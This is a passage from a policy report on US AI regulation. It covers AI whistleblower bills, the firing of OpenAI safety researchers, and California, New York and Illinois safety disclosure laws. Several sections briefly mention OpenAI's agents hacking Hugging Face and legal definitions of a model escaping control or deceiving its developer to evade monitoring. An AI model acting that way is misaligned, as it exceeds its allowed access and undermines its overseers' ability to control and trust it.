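Opponents of AI regulation also appeal to competition. Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation stifles innovation by keeping out new entrants. Venture investors often say the same about safety duties. They have a point, since a reporting requirement that costs Google almost nothing could keep a start-up's only lawyer busy. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that badly designed rules can keep competitors out. SB 53 deals with this by reserving its heavier duties for the largest developers.

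Antimonopoly advocates and venture investors disagree about how to treat the largest companies. The Open Markets Institute wants to block these companies from buying promising start-ups, though a sale to Google or Microsoft may be a venture investor's best available return. It also objects to "acqui-hires", in which a large company hires a start-up's key staff instead of buying the business. The institute rejects deregulation outright and argues that government "must not allow law-breaking to become a competitive advantage". Investors who want fewer rules for start-ups and no new ones for cloud providers may sincerely support competition, but antimonopoly advocates mean something different by the term.

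## Whistleblower protection for AI workers

American employers can usually fire a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, and most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. These laws protect an engineer who tells a regulator that her company is hiding losses from investors. They may not protect her if she warns that a new AI model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, because releasing such a model may break no law. Courts in 47 states also protect workers who report violations of a state's public policy, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). This protection applies only where the state has a policy on the subject.

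Congress has usually closed such gaps one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy (1978), the federal government (1989), airlines (2000) and Wall Street (2010). The 1989 law is the closest model for AI because it protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. It does not apply to private AI companies.

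### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing vested equity worth millions of dollars. In 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities, and to give up the awards that the government pays some whistleblowers. Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements that year. According to Luskin, OpenAI says it has since corrected them.

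In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (printed in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to stop punishing criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

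OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But many of the committee's members sat on OpenAI's board, so an employee who thought the leadership was ignoring a danger would have had to report it to some of the same people.

### What S. 1792 would protect

Grassley introduced S. 1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and it defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays them for work. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it would protect a tester at a ten-person start-up as well as one at Google.

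The bill protects reports of AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone, including a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or near the state of the art. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is lawful. Workers only have to prove that they reasonably believed the conduct fitted one of these definitions.

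Workers can report to a federal regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or any member or committee of Congress. They can also report inside the company, to a supervisor or a colleague they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill also protects people who testify or help in a government investigation. It does not mention journalists, outside researchers or the public.

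A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary makes no final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The case would follow the rules of the airline whistleblower law, under which the worker must show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

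No contract can waive these rights, including an agreement to settle disputes through private arbitration. An exit agreement like OpenAI's would also be unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report.

### Who supports the bill, and where it stands

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, led the bill with Grassley. Two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and two Democrats, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, joined them from the start. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Republican and a Democrat who both represent California, led the House version, H.R. 3460. Coons said he had long worried that technology companies knew far more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers or the public did.

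Six organisations endorsed the bill at its launch, none of them an antimonopoly group. Senator Coons's office, in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), listed three that specialise in whistleblowing or fraud and three that work on AI policy: Encode, ARI and the Center for AI Policy. Encode's Sunny Gandhi called the bill a "safety valve" that would bring national security concerns to regulators in time to prevent harm.

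The letter from 22 groups on 10 June 2025 widened the coalition. Three safety groups signed, but only one antimonopoly group, the Tech Oversight Project. Five of the others specialise in whistleblowing or fraud, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project. Many of the rest work on labour, consumer or youth issues. According to the Office of Senator Grassley, the signers said that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

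The letter makes S. 1792 a shared policy, but one signature is weak evidence that antimonopoly groups are enthusiastic about it. Support in Congress has grown slowly. By February 2026 the Senate bill had six co-sponsors, one more than at its introduction, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, a page from the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed the bill as still in committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

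### The California law and the 2026 House draft

California has gone further than Congress, since SB 53 already protects some AI workers who report dangers that break no law. It covers a frontier developer's employees only if their work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a dangerous loss of control. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. An engineer without those duties who discovers the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts.

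In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of a much larger federal bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) combines safety duties with preemption of state laws on AI development. Section 113 copies most of S. 1792, but it defines "AI violation" as only a breach of federal law, while the earlier bill that Obernolte led plainly covers lawful dangers too.

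The omission may matter less than it seems, because Section 113 also protects disclosures covered by part of the federal employees' whistleblower law, including disclosures of substantial and specific dangers. A court would have to decide whether rules written for civil servants can protect an engineer at a private company. Congress could avoid years of litigation by restoring the wording of S. 1792.

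| | S. 1792 | California's SB 53 | Section 113 of the House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In Senate committee | In force since January 2026 | Discussion draft |
| Workers protected | Current and former employees and contractors | Frontier developers' employees who work on safety risks | Same as S. 1792 |
| Reports of lawful dangers | Yes, if the employer fails to respond appropriately | Yes, if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk | Unclear |
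| Protected recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Same as S. 1792 |
| Outside evaluators | No | No | No |

### Reporting a lawful danger to an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety tester at a large California developer finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of growing a dangerous virus. Her managers add a filter, but she gets around it in an afternoon. They keep using the model inside the company. They have broken no law. She emails her results to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and the company fires her for it.

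S. 1792 would not protect her because the evaluator is not a protected recipient. The subject of her report qualifies, since she could reasonably believe that her managers had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. SB 53 does not protect reports to the evaluator either, although her job and the scale of the danger would probably qualify. Under section 113, she would lose because of the recipient even if she persuaded a court that the law covers lawful dangers.

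This result is especially odd in the House draft, which would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors and give them access to records and staff. Section 113 does not list those auditors among the people to whom an employee can safely report. An employee who volunteered information to an auditor would therefore have no clear protection from dismissal, even though a developer that blocked the auditor's access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

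If the tester had emailed the US Department of Justice instead, both S. 1792 and SB 53 would protect her, and section 113 might. If she had emailed both the department and the evaluator, the company could say it had fired her only for emailing the evaluator. Under S. 1792, it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her even if she had not emailed the department. A careful lawyer would tell her to write to the government first and not to email the evaluator.

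Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a researcher who tests an AI company's model often works for a separate organisation and has no employment contract with the company. S. 1792 would not clearly protect that researcher if the company retaliated, for example by pressing the researcher's employer to take them off the project. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

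### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluation became an urgent issue at the start of October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR, an outside group. Earlier that year, OpenAI had given METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, six days of access to examine how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September, citing reports that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and supplied data on only one week of the operation.

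OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called the conduct a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details in public. Early press reports said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, some of it about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

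Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave separate explanations for their cases in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By their account, Wang's case involved no outsider. She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported the mistake within minutes.

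Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three fired researchers denied leaking a story to the press about AI designs that are harder to monitor. They worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, and asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups.

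Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one, in remarks reproduced in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He did not conclude that OpenAI had been right to fire the three.

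S. 1792 might not have helped the three fired researchers even if Congress had passed it. By their own accounts, they were mostly doing their jobs rather than reporting misconduct. Balesni might have had the best claim, because he discussed his work with board members and senior executives and believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests. He would have had to show that he had told a superior about a danger the company was neglecting, and that this contributed to his dismissal. Neither side has said enough publicly to determine whether he could have.

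S. 1792 better fits an earlier case, OpenAI's 2024 firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had sent the board a memo about weak protection of model weights against foreign spies. *OpenAI #8*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that OpenAI's main official reason for the firing was a different document, which Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. It also reports Aschenbrenner's claim that the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of the security memo. If he is right, S. 1792 would probably have protected him, because the memo described a security vulnerability and went to people with the power to fix it. The bill would not have protected his sharing of the other document with outsiders.

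### Secrets, vague standards and weak penalties

Bullock's doubt about outside disclosure reflects a real risk, since a researcher who sends model designs to a friend at a nonprofit may in effect also be sending them to a competitor or a foreign spy. S. 1792 limits this risk by protecting only "lawful" acts and only reports to the government or within the company. But workers may be unsure which disclosures are lawful. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials when they report a suspected violation of law, but that immunity does not plainly extend to reports of a danger that breaks no law. A worker might therefore need advice on what to leave out of a report.

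Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public disclosure, but only if official channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent and serious danger. This protection would still exclude classified information, and they concede that it has no precedent in American law. Protecting reports to an evaluator who has already signed a confidentiality agreement would be a smaller step. It would cover the tester in the example if the evaluator had such an agreement with her company.

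Employers can reasonably complain that the phrase "appropriately respond" to a danger is unclear, and that any worker who loses an argument about safety could sue. Gitau and colleagues object that the phrase favours employers. A worker would need grounds for believing both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the company could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. They would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, as the law covering federal employees does. This seems better because courts have been interpreting that law for more than three decades.

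The bill also doesn't clearly protect workers who report that a company broke its own promises. Luskin gives the example of OpenAI's allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. A report about that testing would qualify only if it also revealed a breach of federal law or a neglected danger. The definition also leaves out breaches of state AI laws, so a worker who discovered that a company had violated SB 53 might have to frame the report as one about danger.

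The penalties may be too small to deter a rich company. Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court did not count equity as back pay, double the cash portion would roughly equal one year's total pay, and the worker might still lose years of unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to explicitly include equity in back pay and to add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine per violation would be $500 million.

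Workers may also have non-financial reasons not to report. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, and S. 1792 does not protect their immigration status. A worker might also obey an unenforceable secrecy agreement for fear of a lawsuit. To prevent this, the SEC bans companies from impeding reports, and Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI. They still support the bill as it stands, which suggests that they see these faults as reasons to amend it rather than abandon it.

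### Why whistleblower groups refused to trade state laws for the bill

In a December 2025 letter to congressional leaders, the National Whistleblower Center and nine other organisations said that they supported S. 1792 but would not accept it in exchange for preemption. The individual signers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Transparency International U.S., one of the ten organisations, published the letter.

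The signers argued that preemption would end state standards that define what a company must do, and with them the protection for workers who report violations of those standards. They said it would also end protections like SB 53's for people who report catastrophic risks when no one has broken a law. S. 1792 could replace much of the protection for reporting catastrophic risks, but it could not create new safety standards, so workers would have a right to report violations of laws "that no longer exist".

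This argument is strongest against preemption without a federal replacement, which is what the signers feared in 2025. The 2026 House draft would put federal safety duties on frontier developers, giving employees some new violations to report. But the draft also offers the exchange that the whistleblower groups had rejected, and its whistleblower section gives weaker protection than the bill they wanted to employees who report dangers that break no law.

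### Why the camps agree on this policy

Each camp can use S. 1792 for its own purposes. The first half of the bill's definition of an AI violation covers any AI-related breach of federal law, including antitrust law. A 2020 statute already protects employees who report price-fixing and similar crimes, but it does not cover monopolisation. S. 1792 would protect an employee who reported that a cloud provider was illegally shutting out a rival AI developer.

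The policy also avoids remedies on which the two camps disagree. It gives no agency the power to decide who may build a model, so it cannot protect incumbents as licensing might. It costs a small company little unless the company retaliates against someone. A worker who distrusts one regulator can go to another or to any member of Congress, which makes the system harder for a large company to capture. S. 1792 also contains no clause preempting state law, so California could keep its own protections.

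Both camps agree in principle, but they have not given the bill equal priority. Encode and ARI backed S. 1792 from the start, while the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project did not sign the June letter. Not signing does not mean they oppose the bill, and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53, which includes whistleblower clauses. The camps could find it harder to agree on protecting reports to outside evaluators. AI Now already objects to voluntary safety work that the industry shapes, and OpenAI chose its evaluators and limited what they could see.

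## State laws on safety disclosure and incident reporting

Disclosure laws require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the government. Unlike whistleblower protections, they don't depend on an employee deciding to speak. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier developers. California's law came out of a campaign that AI safety groups and an antimonopoly group ran together through two legislative sessions.

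### The three sponsors of SB 1047

The campaign began in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis included each sponsor's reasons, which had little in common.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund relied on warnings from researchers, including a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cited METR, which had tested early models for OpenAI and Anthropic and thought developers now had to check whether new models could copy themselves or cause a catastrophe. Encode Justice wanted testing before release, protection against hackers, limits on dangerous abilities, and monitoring after release, with a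 shutdown if necessary.

Economic Security California Action argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models and owned businesses upstream and downstream, so they could offer some competitors better prices or deals than others. The AI safety bill at that point required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices, and it banned price discrimination. Narechania and Sitaraman favour this kind of non-discrimination rule.

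Safety advocates sometimes made arguments that an antimonopoly group could also have made. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but worried that private donations to the bill's public computing cluster would lead to regulatory capture. It also wanted independent audits because "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework".

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 was meant to prevent disasters as well as reveal risks. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down promptly, and publish a redacted safety protocol.

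The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

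Wiener had already softened the bill by then. Under the April 2024 version, a developer that thought its model incapable of such harm would have certified this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. The June version dropped that procedure but still required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" of safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The final text required only reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Late amendments also moved oversight from the planned office to the attorney general, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) explained.

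Industry groups still opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that it would require developers to guard against "imagined threats" and would entrench the largest companies by treating models built on existing ones more leniently than new ones. Wiener replied that only a handful of developers would have any new duties. According to the June analysis, the bill did not create a licensing regime, and the required risk assessments resembled what the companies already said they did.

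Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach.

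*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, includes the sponsors' reactions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with public safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a rich industry that wanted to avoid regulation, and said that most Californians wanted their leaders to prioritise AI safety. She did not mention cloud prices, and her group evidently cared about the safety rules as well as the bill's competition provisions.

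### From prevention to disclosure

SB 53 began in early 2025 covering only whistleblowers and the computing cluster. In a June report, Newsom's experts recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener announced amendments along these lines in July, and Encode AI (2025) praised the result as a "trust-but-verify" approach.

The Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that July, the group and its allies stressed that the bill demanded little of companies, which would have to explain their chosen approach and follow it but not meet any particular technical standard. They also praised the computing cluster as a way to "democratize AI research", so safety advocates were now making the antimonopoly advocates' argument too.

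When Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action's parent organisation, Economic Security Project, again emphasised market power. It said in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) that the cluster would "dilute this concentrated market" in cloud computing. In the same release, Olle welcomed the chance to hold AI developers accountable to the public.

Safety and antimonopoly advocates both made concessions on SB 53. The bill has no duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, ban on releasing dangerous models or annual audit. It also has no rule on cloud prices, and work on the cluster depends on funding from the legislature. The sponsors kept the parts that were hardest to oppose. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the disclosure rules, and the Assembly passed the expanded version 45–7 in September, according to the California Legislature (2025).

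The more important change in the second bill, SB 53, was in what it required of frontier model developers. Like the first bill, SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's complaint about size does not explain why he signed it.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model escapes the control of its developer or user, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

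A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the framework has to explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

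A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

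Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

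Companies may remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

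### What counts as an incident

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. The July 2025 version of the bill would have made developers report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final version requires them to report theft of the weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. A developer could therefore discover that a foreign government had copied its most dangerous model and have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

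If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if no one is harmed. This requirement does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face hack shows how much these definitions can leave out. No one is known to have been hurt, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the hack only if its AI agents had deceived the company and this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 1047 defined incidents to include a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That wording fits the hack better, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much the hack raised the risk.

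Narrow definitions are useful because officials might miss serious test results if companies had to report every odd one. But the theft of model weights is a clear event that developers would rarely need to report, and the state would have a better chance of limiting the damage if it knew before anyone was hurt. A safety group that wanted to strengthen SB 53 with a small change could start by restoring the July wording on theft.

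### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was tougher than California's SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, required independent audits, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the audit requirement, but kept the 72-hour deadline. The amended act also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services.

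Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that most of the duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's.

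| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |

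The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously on 27 May (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). OpenAI backed it, while industry trade groups opposed it (da Costa, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*). OpenAI may have decided that audits are reasonable, or it may have preferred a familiar set of state rules to something stricter. Neither its support nor the unanimous vote is evidence of an alliance between AI safety and antimonopoly advocates, so California is still the clearest case of joint sponsorship.

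The three laws are similar enough to work almost like a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and notes that developers sell the same models across the country. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A company that prepared one framework to satisfy all three laws would have little reason to write a weaker one for Texas. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, at least for frontier safety, though the different deadlines and audit rules still add some work.

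Each law also lets a developer meet some state duties by complying with a suitable federal standard, which can keep state rules from duplicating federal ones. In California, that standard must be at least as strict as the state's. In California and New York, the option covers only incident reporting, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In Illinois, a federal standard must also match the state's requirements for risk assessment and independent audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates Illinois law.

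### What outsiders can learn so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough to produce evidence about compliance, and much of that evidence is confidential. Companies' frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual anonymized summary of incidents by 1 January 2027. Until then, the lack of publicly known incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

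The published documents also do not show that the law changed anything, because the largest developers were producing similar ones before they had to. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said that the bill would formalise practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. A better test is whether the law stops companies from backsliding. A large developer that released a new frontier model weeks before its safety results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be violating SB 53.

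The reports may not be detailed enough to compare companies. The Assembly committee warned that existing model cards, which serve the same purpose as system cards, vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. SB 53 lets companies keep using these documents and does not prescribe how they should measure risk. One company might describe dozens of tests of whether its model could help someone develop biological weapons while another summarised its tests in a paragraph, and both could comply.

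Late amendments also removed disclosure requirements that would have helped readers judge outside evaluations. The July 2025 version would have required companies to disclose how much access an evaluator had before release, how independent the evaluator was, and what restrictions the company had placed on the evaluator's work. The final law requires large developers to disclose only how much evaluators were involved. The limits that OpenAI reportedly placed on the Hugging Face investigation show why these details matter.

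### Does disclosure favour the largest companies?

Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53's paperwork would burden start-ups and divert money from useful products. If this were the law's main effect, antimonopoly groups would have good reason to oppose it.

SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by exempting frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework and the risk summaries. These developers still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, and most of those facts would fit on a page. A start-up that has never trained a frontier model has no duties under the law. Much of Chamber of Progress's criticism concerned an earlier version of the bill, which lacked the lighter requirements for smaller developers.

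The exemption protects competition but somewhat weakens safety. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups cited DeepSeek as evidence that a small company can build a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Newsom's experts had also cautioned against rules based on the size of the developer. The trade groups had an interest in criticising the bill, but they were right about this gap in its coverage. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year from 2027, though only the legislature can make them.

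Mandatory disclosure could help more careful companies compete. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments into "a level playing field", and Anthropic warned that without it, developers might cut back their safety programmes to keep up with rivals. A careful developer loses less by publishing its test results if every large developer has to do the same. The effect on the race between developers is limited, however, because a company that delays a risky release can still fall behind its rivals.

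### Does it ask too little?

Critics on the other side can object that a company may write a weak framework, follow it and face no penalty. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, but does not say how much risk is acceptable. The Illinois audits will not solve this because, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors will check whether companies meet their own standards. They might catch a company that skipped the tests it promised, but they could not require better tests.

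The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and at 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. A company that expected to earn more than $1 million from an early release might break its own framework and pay the fine, especially if it thought the attorney general was unlikely to find out.

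Supporters can reply that publishing a promise makes it enforceable. Before 2026, a company could quietly abandon a voluntary safety commitment. Now a large developer that weakens its framework must publish and explain the change, so journalists, customers and its own staff can challenge it. Lawmakers can also use the reports to decide which stricter rules, if any, are needed.

This reply depends on companies writing frameworks specific enough for someone to notice a breach. But the law gives companies a reason to write vague ones, because vague promises are harder to break. The industry groups gave another reason for vagueness when they compared detailed disclosure of cybersecurity practices to a bank publishing the location of its cameras. That comparison justifies hiding some details from the public, but not from a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy. An auditor could also usefully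 report that a promise was too vague to check, even without the power to rewrite it.

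## The 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois could pass their safety laws only because Congress had left states free to regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Washington tried to end that freedom in a budget bill, then in the annual defence bill, and finally by executive order.

### The House moratorium

The first attempt was a provision in the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. A House committee approved it on 14 May 2025, and the full House passed the bill eight days later by a single vote. For ten years, Section 43201(c) would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. It covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", a category that includes fairly simple software for scoring tenants, job applicants or patients. The bill contained no federal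 safety rules to replace the state laws.

Opponents disagreed about how much the ban would block. In a letter to House leaders on 19 May, more than 140 organisations called it a "total immunity provision". But they also complained that states would struggle to enforce general laws on negligence and discrimination without knowing how an AI system worked, which implied that those laws would survive. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the ban would block even lawsuits over deaths and injuries. "Total immunity" was an exaggeration, because the House text made an exception for general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. But a state law written specifically for AI, such as a duty to publish a safety plan, would have been unenforceable.

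### The case for a single national rule

Trump's main argument was that under a patchwork of state laws, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules" (quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). Companies sell much the same AI model across the country, so if one state bans a feature, they may have to remove it everywhere. On this view, California's legislature could set AI policy for Texans, who have no vote there.

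Trump also argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and let China "easily catch us", according to Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts*.

Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, made a more detailed case for the ban in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. The group had joined a campaign led by Americans for Prosperity, a free-market organisation. It argued that AI systems naturally operate across state lines, and that Congress has often stepped in when separate state rules threatened a national market. It said a short pause would give Congress time to write lasting rules before the first states' choices became national standards, while federal agencies kept their existing powers. The group also argued that conflicting rules favour large incumbents, which can afford the legal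 costs more easily than start-ups can.

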